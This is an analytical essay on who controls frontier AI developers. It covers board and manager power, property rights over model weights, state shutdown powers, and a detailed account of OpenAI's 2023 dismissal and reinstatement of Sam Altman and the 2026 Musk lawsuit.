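Owners who trust their managers may do better with a less-informed board. If managers kept working as hard as before, a better-informed board would help the owners whether or not the two sides wanted similar things. Once managers adjust their effort in response, the owners lose about 5 if the two sides want similar things and gain about 4 if they don't, before paying for the board's extra information. The owners break even when the option managers prefer is worth about 68 to the owners.

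That conclusion applies to open-ended choices, such as what to train next. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is and more checking makes people behave better. A board can therefore check for skipped mandatory tests or unauthorized copying of weights without discouraging good ideas.

Managers also influence how much the board knows. A well-informed board is useful to them when they have found nothing themselves, but inconvenient when they already have a favourite option. They gain from helping the board investigate only if the board's favourite is worth more to them than a fraction e of their own, or 90 per cent if e is 0.9. So the managers who know the most have the least reason to share it. Urgency also helps managers, because directors have little time to study the test results if a rival has just released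 a model and managers want an answer by Friday.

The basic model assumes that the option managers prefer is never bad for the owners. If it might be, an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until managers produce evidence that rules out the harmful options. This works only if the directors can verify the evidence, which for a frontier model would probably require their own technical staff.

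### Power through access

Access, like information, is a source of power that owners cannot simply claim. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that people in a company gain power through access to a critical resource, meaning something scarce that production depends on, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. Access gives someone the chance to work with the resource and become good enough at it to be hard to replace. It does not include the right to sell the resource or to keep others away from it.

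In the Grossman-Hart-Moore model, ownership rewards people who invest in a working relationship. Rajan and Zingales argue that access can do this better because the power it brings depends more closely on making the right investment. Someone who owned part of an AI model's weights could profit by selling that share, but an engineer with access to the training system has to learn how it works before gaining any power from it.

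Suppose an engineer spends two years learning why long training runs fail and how to restart them. The engineer owns no shares and has no right to copy the weights. But if nobody else can rescue a failed run, the next model depends on the engineer's cooperation, and the company has to listen to the engineer's demands about pay or what the model is for. Buying more chips doesn't give the owners that skill. The engineer's power is mostly over future training, and it shrinks when a colleague learns the same skill.

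Managers usually decide who works on what, so they influence which employees become hard to replace. Managers can also become hard to replace. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors were worried about the agency's direction and tried to discipline him by cutting his pay. He left and took key executives and some important clients with him, so the shareholders' agency lost a sizeable part of its business.

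Departures like this have become easier because people with good ideas can raise money elsewhere and buy the same equipment. Rajan and Zingales cite Amar Bhide's finding that 71 per cent of the companies on a list of fast-growing young firms had founders who were exploiting an opportunity their previous employer had created. A group leaving a frontier developer would need far more money than most of these founders to train its own model, so the strength of its threat to leave and build a rival depends on how likely it is to find a rich backer or another developer that wants to hire it.

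Owners can try to win back some of this power. Rajan and Zingales suggest that directors should take an interest in who reports to whom and who deals with which clients, as well as choosing and paying the top managers. At an AI developer, that might mean insisting that two teams each be able to complete a training run. Owners can also give employees shares that they forfeit by leaving too soon, though the owners then give up part of the income to keep control of the rest.

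### The power to dismiss

A good argument for the owners' control is that boards can dismiss managers, and the threat of dismissal can work without anyone carrying it out. A chief executive who would lose 100 by being dismissed has no reason to make a decision worth 10 if the chance of dismissal is one in ten or higher. Fama and Jensen point out that newspapers regularly report boards removing executives who had seemed dominant. If the board fails to act, an outsider can buy enough shares to replace it, though not at a developer whose shares aren't for sale on the open market.

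A minority shareholder can sometimes defeat the people who run a company. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him use of the company's proxy system in the 1929 annual election. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders at his own expense, while Stewart had the support of the whole board and appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned stock. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes, and Stewart left the company. Means doubted that someone with the same stake but less money and prestige could have done it.

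Removing Stewart was expensive, and that expense affects how much freedom managers have. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which managers can act without permission and the principal, here the board, can reverse a decision later at a cost. If reversal costs 40, the board will step in to prevent a loss of 100 but will tolerate a loss of 20. Managers can therefore ignore the owners' wishes as long as the damage stays below 40.

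If the board reverses the release of a hosted model, the company might lose sales and anger some customers. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the board cannot reverse the release, because it cannot recall the copies. It can still dismiss the managers afterwards, but it can control the release only before the weights go out.

Managers may keep their jobs because they do what the owners want or because the board needs them, so the rarity of dismissals doesn't show who is in control. The damage from losing a manager also depends on who else would leave, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. If the staff who know how to train the next model would leave with the chief executive, the board may have to tolerate a good deal before dismissal becomes worthwhile.

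## The case that control belongs to whoever can copy a model or shut it off

A shareholder's vote and a manager's knowledge both count for less if a stranger can run the same model or a government can switch it off. Some economists hold that legal title to an asset is worth only as much as the power to keep others away from it. By that reasoning, people with a copy of a frontier model's weights and states that can stop its servers would have control, even if they have no title to the model.

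### Economic rights and legal rights

In *The property rights model*, Barzel (2012) distinguishes legal rights, which the state assigns to a person, from economic rights, which are a person's ability to enjoy a piece of property. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, quotes a version of this definition in which economic rights depend on what people "believe they can do". People plan according to these beliefs, so a developer that expects thieves to copy its next model will probably spend less on training it, whatever its legal rights are.

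The book chapter *Economic Property Rights* equates economic rights with de facto rights and legal rights with de jure ones. It defines an economic right as a person's ability, in expected terms, to exercise a choice over something. The strength of the right is the probability that the choice will hold. If a developer decides that only hospitals may use its model, and there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody else will manage to use it, the developer's economic right is strong but not certain.

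Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights because police and courts enforce them, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for economic rights. According to the chapter, squatters have a weaker hold on their land than legal owners do because they can expect less police protection, not because they lack a deed. A thief who can use stolen goods has an economic right to them but no legal right.

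Cole and Grossman object in *The Meaning of Property Rights* that economists define property rights differently from lawyers and judges, which causes confusion and could lead to bad policy. It is odd to say that a burglar has a right to your television. But the argument about control doesn't depend on the word "right", since the burglar can watch the television whether or not we call that a right.

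### When exclusion is worth its cost

Keeping people out takes fences, guards and lawsuits. Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that exclusive rights develop when their gains become larger than their costs. His main example is hunting land around Quebec. Before the fur trade, anyone could hunt anywhere. Each catch left less game for other hunters, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. European demand then raised the value of furs and the amount of hunting, and by the early eighteenth century families were developing their own territories and marking the boundaries on trees.

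On the south-western plains, no animal had commercial value comparable to that of furs, and the grazing herds wandered so widely that confining them would have cost too much, so private hunting land did not develop there. Model weights are valuable, as furs were, but they are as hard to confine as the herds.

The Quebec hunters also divided the rights to a single animal. A starving man could eat a beaver that belonged to someone else if he left the fur and the tail.

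Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, complained that Demsetz had ignored the cost of forming exclusive rights. This is a little unfair, given what Demsetz wrote about the plains, but Umbeck added the important point that more valuable property attracts more thieves and so costs more to guard. Exclusive rights will emerge as an asset gains value only if the cost of exclusion rises more slowly than the value does. Suppose guarding land costs 10 plus 0.6 times the land's value. Land worth 20 would cost 22 to guard, so no one would guard it, but land worth 100 would cost only 70 to guard, so exclusion would be worthwhile.

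This calculation assumes that land open to everyone yields its owner nothing. Umbeck explains why that is roughly true of gold land. New miners keep coming as long as they can earn more than an ordinary wage, and by the time they stop, the land produces no surplus for anybody. Weights are different because a developer can still sell its model after a thief copies them.

### Two holders of the same weights

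When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner loses only exclusivity. Unlike the owner of a stolen car, they can still run the model, change it and charge for it.

Suppose a model earns 100 for a sole holder and 60 for each of two competing holders, and a thief has to spend 25 on chips and staff to run it. The thief gains 35 and the owner loses 40, although the owner's legal title is unchanged. The next table extends the example to more copies, with invented figures for the third and fourth holders.

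| Holders | Income of each | Gain to each copier after costs of 25 | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

New copiers stop arriving once four parties hold the weights, for the same reason that miners stopped arriving at the gold fields. At the gold-field price of 70, security would be worth buying against a leak that let everyone copy the weights, but not against a single thief who keeps them private, because stopping that thief would save only 40.

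*Economic Property Rights* contrasts two roommates, who limit each other's choices in a shared apartment, with a landowner and a farmer who divide a crop and can each do as they like with their share. Two holders of the same weights can each run or retrain the model as they like, as the landowner and the farmer can with their crop, but they limit each other's choices when they look for customers, as the roommates do.

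The owner would pay up to 40 for the stolen copy to stay unused, and the thief should accept anything over 35, but Demsetz describes why such deals fail. In his example, a farmer asks an engineer to stop building a dam on communal land. The engineer can promise to stop, but can't promise that another engineer won't take over the job. A thief is in the same position if anyone else might have the weights. The thief also can't prove that the last copy is gone, so the owner could pay 38 and still face a competitor.

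### Why developers cannot recall released weights

To recall a model, the developer has to find and delete every copy, because anyone with a single surviving copy can make more. Suppose the developer has a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each copy. Its chance of deleting them all is about 90 per cent with ten copies, 37 per cent with a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 with a thousand. A real recall would do much worse, since many copies would be on private machines the developer doesn't know about.

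*De Facto and De Jure Property Rights*, by Alston, Harris and Mueller, defines a frontier as land so far from the central government that enforcing property rights there is prohibitively expensive. A private computer in an uncooperative country is a frontier in that sense, even if it is in a capital city.

Once others have copies of a model, whether through a leak or a deliberate release, the developer can train a safer version, but each holder decides whether to install it. *Responsibility follows control* therefore treats release as possibly the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control over a dangerous model. It would let a government block publication only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already make it, and that the block would reduce that danger rather than shift the release to another country or website.

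A licence still has some effect after a developer releases a model. The Kimi K3 licence lets people run the model freely, but a large host must reach an agreement with Moonshot AI over the income. Large hosts have a reason to pay because Moonshot AI can find them and sue. A licence also reassures cautious companies that they may use the model. Leaked weights come with no such permission, so a thief selling access openly will probably have fewer respectable customers than a licensed host.

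### Force as the base of property

Demsetz expected people to divide up an asset when it became more valuable. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* asks why the hunters in his example didn't fight over it instead, and concludes that he had assumed rules that made violence unrewarding.

California in 1848 had hardly any such rules. The United States had just acquired the territory from Mexico, and Umbeck writes that the military governor abolished the Mexican law on mining claims without replacing it. Soldiers earned 7 dollars a month, and many deserted to look for gold. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land, but they agreed on claims among themselves and kept others off. The government held title to the land but could not exclude anyone. The law eventually recognized the miners' claims. California told its courts in 1851 to respect the miners'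 customs, and in 1866 Congress let claimants buy the land for 5 dollars an acre plus the cost of a survey.

*Might Makes Rights* (Umbeck 1981) argues that property rights rest on force. If so, a miner will respect an agreement only while it gives him about as much as he could get by fighting, and legal title records an existing balance of force.

Later research on the gold rush makes possession look less secure. Clay and Wright (2011), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, report that claim jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured jumpers who would work the ground sooner. According to *Order Without Law?*, the mining codes paid as much attention to the rights of claim jumpers as to those of claim holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, blame this insecurity on the growing number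 of miners. At the end of 1848 there were at most 10,000 miners, who helped one another keep jumpers away. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, which gave each miner more reason to leave the policing to others.

Boyce and Bruner also model a society in which people can put their resources into production, weapons or protecting everyone's property. Left to themselves, they put nothing into shared protection. A king can end the conflict by taxing them to fund it, but a king with that much power can also take their property. William the Conqueror granted land to his followers, then sometimes took it back and sold it to a higher bidder. An AI developer has a similar problem, because it relies on the police and courts of a state that could also close it down.

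### The state's power to stop a model

A government can stop a hosted model without holding its weights or employing anyone who understands them. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. The order didn't enable officials to run or improve either model. But Hart and Moore defined ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset, and by that definition a state that can exclude a developer from its own model has much of what ownership involves.

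Merely threatening a shutdown gives a government bargaining power. If a model earns its developer 1 a day, a 30-day shutdown would cost the developer 30, so it should accept any demand that costs less. The shutdown may also hurt the government, particularly if its own agencies use the model. If the government would lose 40 from the shutdown and gain only 20 from the concession, the developer has good reason to doubt the threat.

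None of this works on weights people have already downloaded. A government can close the large hosts in its own country, but it would still have to find every copy, as a developer attempting a recall would.

### Arguments for and against state control

If property rests on force, governments will take control of frontier AI once they want it enough, because they have the most force. *How Secure Are Property Rights?* gives a more benign account of the same power, in which citizens authorise one enforcer so that private enforcers don't have to fight each other.

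*Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives several reasons why the state should have the final say. A company that can suspend its service during a war has something close to a veto over military action. Terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and democracies normally leave it to legislatures, courts and military authorities to decide what they mean. If each developer wrote its own rules, the same operation could comply with one supplier's and break another's. The American government also increasingly treats frontier models like advanced chips, as a technology to keep from China.

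The military argument is persuasive about who should direct an army. It is a weaker justification for controlling what a developer sells to everybody else, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another or pay for its own model. The argument about China does apply to ordinary sales, but it weakens as open-weight models catch up.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to a small group deciding who may use the models by criteria that outsiders cannot see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but a published law sets out its powers. RUSI expects countries that fear losing access to American models to build their own or turn to open ones, many of them Chinese. Tight control could therefore leave Washington with less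 influence over the AI that other countries use.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order* takes a free-market position, calling for "privatization, not centralization" and a congressional ban on subsidies, public-private partnerships and coercive national frameworks. In Boyce and Bruner's economic model, a despot who taxes people's initial resources cannot both seize the surplus and give people a reason to produce it. This suggests an economic reason for government restraint, since a developer that expects the state to take its next AI model has less reason to pay for training it.

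Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which Fried quotes, rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". His main concern was the power of private companies, but the same reasoning applies to a government whose only claim to a model is that it can cut the connection.

### Governing through a few firms

A state can gain from the developers' position without taking them over. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* borrows the chokepoint idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how some states control other parties' access to crucial points in economic and information networks. In a "chokepoint state", the government organises its work around such points and uses them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Frontier AI has few developers, so a government has few points to control.

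The essay applies this to an American order of June 2026 that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The developers and the government would then choose "trusted partners" for early access, and the order does not limit how long that early access can last. Taking part is voluntary, but the large developers have reason to agree because official approval makes them look responsible and helps keep smaller rivals out. Neither side could ration access alone, since the government has no frontier model and the developers have no public authority.

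RUSI is less sure that the firms benefit. It agrees that a trusted developer may win government contracts, but warns that without a common standard, developers have to negotiate individually and are easier to pressure. Which account is right may depend on whether a company is in favour with the government at the time. Just Security also concedes that the order may achieve nothing, like many of the administration's initiatives.

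### The limits of possession and force

Someone who can't run a copy of the weights can do little with it except sell it. RUSI stresses the importance of operator skill and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The attackers had the skill to use the model and did not need to steal its weights.

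A stolen copy also loses value as newer models come out. Suppose the thief's income from it halves every year, from 60 to 30 and then 15. With costs of 25 a year, the thief gains 35 in the first year and 5 in the second, then stops because income no longer covers costs. A developer that still has its researchers, data and chips can release a successor after a year and be the only one who holds it. This helps only against theft for profit, since someone who wants a model for a single attack doesn't need it to be up to date or to make money.

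Courts can limit a government's control over AI models. Just Security expects American courts to block any compulsory permit scheme that no statute authorizes, even with a Supreme Court majority friendly to the president. Courts can also disagree with each other, as two did in 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

States also need the developers' future models. Fried reports that Washington lifted its June restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government early access to future models. A government could seize the weights of a current model by force, but early access to future models is useful only if the people who train them keep working.

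## Can a board remove the people who run the company? OpenAI in November 2023

A board of directors, like a government that seizes a model, still needs the people who can build the next one. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal right to do so, as Altman later acknowledged. Within five days the directors had voted to bring him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

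### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and Microsoft became its largest investor. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) reports that the board ran the nonprofit, the nonprofit owned a management company called OpenAI GP LLC, and that company controlled the for-profit business.

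OpenAI's board had six members. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the month of the dismissal, names three co-founders: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of the board could add or remove directors. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses human abilities. This decision would limit Microsoft's rights, because its early agreements excluded technology beyond that point.

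OpenAI's directors had a duty to "humanity" and answered to no shareholders. At most companies, a dismissed chief executive can ask the shareholders to vote the directors out. Nobody outside OpenAI's board could vote its directors out, so Altman's supporters had to find another way to put pressure on them.

Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, and there were only three independent directors, so the decision depended on Sutskever. He testified under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it hadn't seemed feasible until several other directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

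### The five days

The directors voted 4–0 to remove Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). OpenAI announced that Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, said he was leaving. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left later that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

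Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning, Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival such as Google. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a company that could employ them and their colleagues, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

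That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. The directors could not depend on Shear either. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

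By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Employees were signing a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. A post that day, quoted by Search Engine Journal (2023), reported that 701 of 778 employees had signed, or 90 per cent. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives the final number as over 750, which would be more than 96 per cent of the same staff. Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible, signed a petition for Altman's return.

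Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to believe. Suppose staying at OpenAI without Altman is worth 60 to an engineer, and looking for a new job alone is worth 40. The engineer might sign a letter but would probably stay. If a job at Microsoft with the same colleagues is worth 80, leaving becomes the better choice. Staying also becomes less attractive as others leave, so a few departures can set off many more.

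Employees had money at stake too. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy shares from its staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt. Employees may have signed the letter because they were loyal to Altman, worried about the sale or reluctant to be the only one on their team who hadn't signed, and we can't tell which from the signatures alone.

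The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman agreed to return on conditions, including a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". The directors, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him, and Shear's two days as chief executive ended on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo.

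### What came out later

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board removed him because of a breakdown of trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

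Much more emerged from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who had left the board in 2018. The trial ran from late April to May 2026 in Oakland, California. Toner testified that a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event, had led to the dismissal. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and she thought the nonprofit structure could work only if managers kept the board informed.

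Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever believed what she told him and didn't check it with the other people involved. He said it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested some people the directors might talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had. He also admitted that he had relied on second-hand knowledge about whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through OpenAI's safety review. In his view, the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

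In the same live blog, Field and Lopatto (2026) report from Toner's testimony that the directors hadn't let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft or other investors. Murati testified that the process could not be trusted and that OpenAI had come close to falling apart. Yet she had supplied much of the evidence, and when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always", according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026).

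The witnesses disagreed about why the board acted. Altman attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a loss of trust, and refused to accept that the directors had fired him for lying. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes him denying that he had tried to deceive them. WilmerHale's conclusion about trust fits either account, since directors can lose trust in an honest chief executive as well as a dishonest one. On safety, that conclusion is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's memo, which Piedmont Exedra reports complained of an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Perhaps the directors worried less about the dangers of any particular product than about whether they would be told about them.

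Accounts of Microsoft's part conflict as well. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he aimed to stabilise OpenAI. A lawyer for Musk called him instrumental in the reinstatement. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, while Taylor said the outgoing directors "technically" appointed their successors. These statements are consistent, because the directors had the formal right to fill the seats but did so under pressure from a company that could hire their whole staff.

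Press reports conflict even on Sutskever's own view of the week. Piedmont Exedra reports that he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, but Wang connects the phrase with the dismissal. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Sutskever regretted the reinstatement, while a CNN report that Wang reproduces seems to mean that he regretted the dismissal. All the accounts agree that he feared for OpenAI's survival.

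### What the verdict decided

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

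On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). So they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The Next Web points out that the verdict also left open whether a donor can bring such a case, since state authorities normally enforce a charity's purpose.

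Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

A ruling for Musk would have shown that a court can order Altman's removal, but the employees could have threatened to leave in response, as they did when the board fired him.

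### Which powers the board could have used

The directors could formally have told OpenAI's managers how to use any of the six powers over its models, within the limits of the company's contracts, but they would have needed people to carry out the instructions. The table gives a rough estimate of whose help each power would have required.

| Power | Help the board needed | Limits even with that help |
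|---|---|---|
| Copy | One person with access to the weights | Whoever received the copy would need chips and know-how |
| Run | The team that operated the service | Microsoft supplied the computing |
| Change | A large share of the researchers | Training takes weeks or months |
| Grant or refuse access | A few administrators | Microsoft sold its own products based on the models |
| Stop | A few administrators | Copies on Microsoft's machines might have survived |
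| Take the income | Finance staff | Contracts promised investors a share |

The independent directors probably couldn't have accessed the weights directly. Sutskever thought Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Neither is likely to have had a login for the machines that stored the models. Sutskever may have had one as chief scientist, but he soon changed sides. An interim chief executive could have ordered an engineer to access the weights, but Murati wanted Altman back and Shear was threatening to resign.

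One or two willing administrators might still have been enough for the board to take ChatGPT offline or have the weights copied. But to train a better model, the board would have needed many of the people who had signed the letter. No public account suggests that the directors tried any of this.

The directors had the power to refuse to reinstate Altman and let the company collapse. When executives warned them that it would collapse and that this would defeat OpenAI's mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which that was true but didn't think this was one of them.

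Toner's argument makes sense if a collapse would end dangerous work. Microsoft's job offer meant that much of the work would probably continue at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have no say. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which he later said referred to computing, products and the API. He told the court that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology would not simply have disappeared. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

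A merger with Anthropic would have made the board much less dependent on OpenAI's existing staff. Even if many employees had left, Anthropic's managers and researchers could have continued work on OpenAI's models. After the merger talks failed, the board had no comparable way to replace the employees, who could readily work elsewhere.

### Why the dismissal failed

One reading of the week is that the board never had real power over Altman. He came close to this view on a podcast in 2024, when he accepted that the directors could legally fire him but said "in practice it didn't quite work". He called that a governance failure.

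Altman's dismissal did take effect, and other people held his job for several days. Sutskever had waited a year for a favourable majority on the board, and Altman made a new board a condition of his return. Both would have cared less about who sat on the board if it had been powerless. The directors had the formal authority to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep enough of the company together without him to make the decision last.

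Others blame the directors for preparing badly. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he couldn't get a clear explanation from them. The directors could have checked the memo's claims, chosen a successor who agreed with the decision and given the staff reasons on the first day. Secrecy before the vote is understandable, since a chief executive who hears of a plan to dismiss him has time to organise against it. But that doesn't explain why Shear, whom the board had appointed, was still asking for evidence afterwards.

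Better explanations might have won over some employees, but probably not enough. Murati knew most of the complaints because she had supplied them, and she still wanted Altman back. Sutskever had written the memo, but he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared OpenAI would fall apart. A fuller announcement would have done little to reduce that fear. A successor the researchers respected and an understanding with Microsoft before the vote would probably have helped more.

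The staff and investors can also be seen as a legitimate check on a board that answered only to itself. Employees had worked with Altman and would have to live with the result, and more than nine in ten signed the letter. Nadella argued that new directors needed to be mature enough to "make sure OpenAI doesn't blow up".

Employees and Microsoft influenced the outcome, but it is harder to establish that their influence was legitimate. The employees signed their letter after hearing little from the board about its reasons, and many had a financial stake in the outcome. Microsoft had put 13 billion dollars into OpenAI and had a duty to its own shareholders. The founders had designed OpenAI's structure to resist that kind of pressure. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that directors should dismiss a chief executive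 who isn't advancing the mission. By that standard, the staff's views are useful evidence about the mission, but they don't determine whether the board should dismiss the chief executive.

The public evidence best supports the view that the board failed because it prepared poorly and faced a strong threat from staff to leave. The board's mistakes made it easier for staff to unite against it, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. It is still uncertain whether a careful board would have succeeded.

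The most useful evidence would be a record of when each employee signed the letter and how many accepted jobs at Microsoft. If most signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, loyalty or anger at the board was probably enough to reverse the dismissal. If signatures rose sharply after employees learned of the offer, it mattered more. Confidential interviews could show how many would have left, and how many signed because of the share sale or pressure from colleagues.

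WilmerHale's full report and the board's minutes could show what the directors knew, what advice they took and whether they had planned for a revolt. If they had planned for one and still lost control, that would strengthen the case that they lacked real power. Evidence that Altman had misled the directors on important matters would support the view that the board failed mainly by explaining so little, provided the staff would have changed their minds on seeing it. If the staff had seen that evidence and still judged that keeping Altman served the mission, their resistance would look more like a legitimate check. The best test would be a similar dismissal at another developer, with a successor ready, investors informed and the reasons public from the first day.

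## Can voting rights and trusts settle control in advance?

No developer has run that test since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead rewritten the rules on who appoints their directors, while Meta, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX rely on owners who hold most of the votes. All five are trying to settle disputes without knowing what they will be about. One way to compare them is to ask who can replace the chief executive, block a release or change the rules, and whether anyone has ever used these powers against the managers.

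### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft holds about 27 per cent. The Foundation's power comes from a special share, Class N. According to Fortune (2026), this share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and the Foundation would keep that control even if it sold its other shares.

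Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, sets out the main terms. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. In safety and security decisions, the company may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees these decisions and can order managers to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

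OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both supervise charities. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California won concessions on using charitable assets for their intended purpose, putting safety first and keeping OpenAI in the state. Delaware set similar conditions and asked for advance notice of major governance changes. California has shown that it will sue OpenAI, although its November 2026 lawsuit concerns an attack by AI agents.

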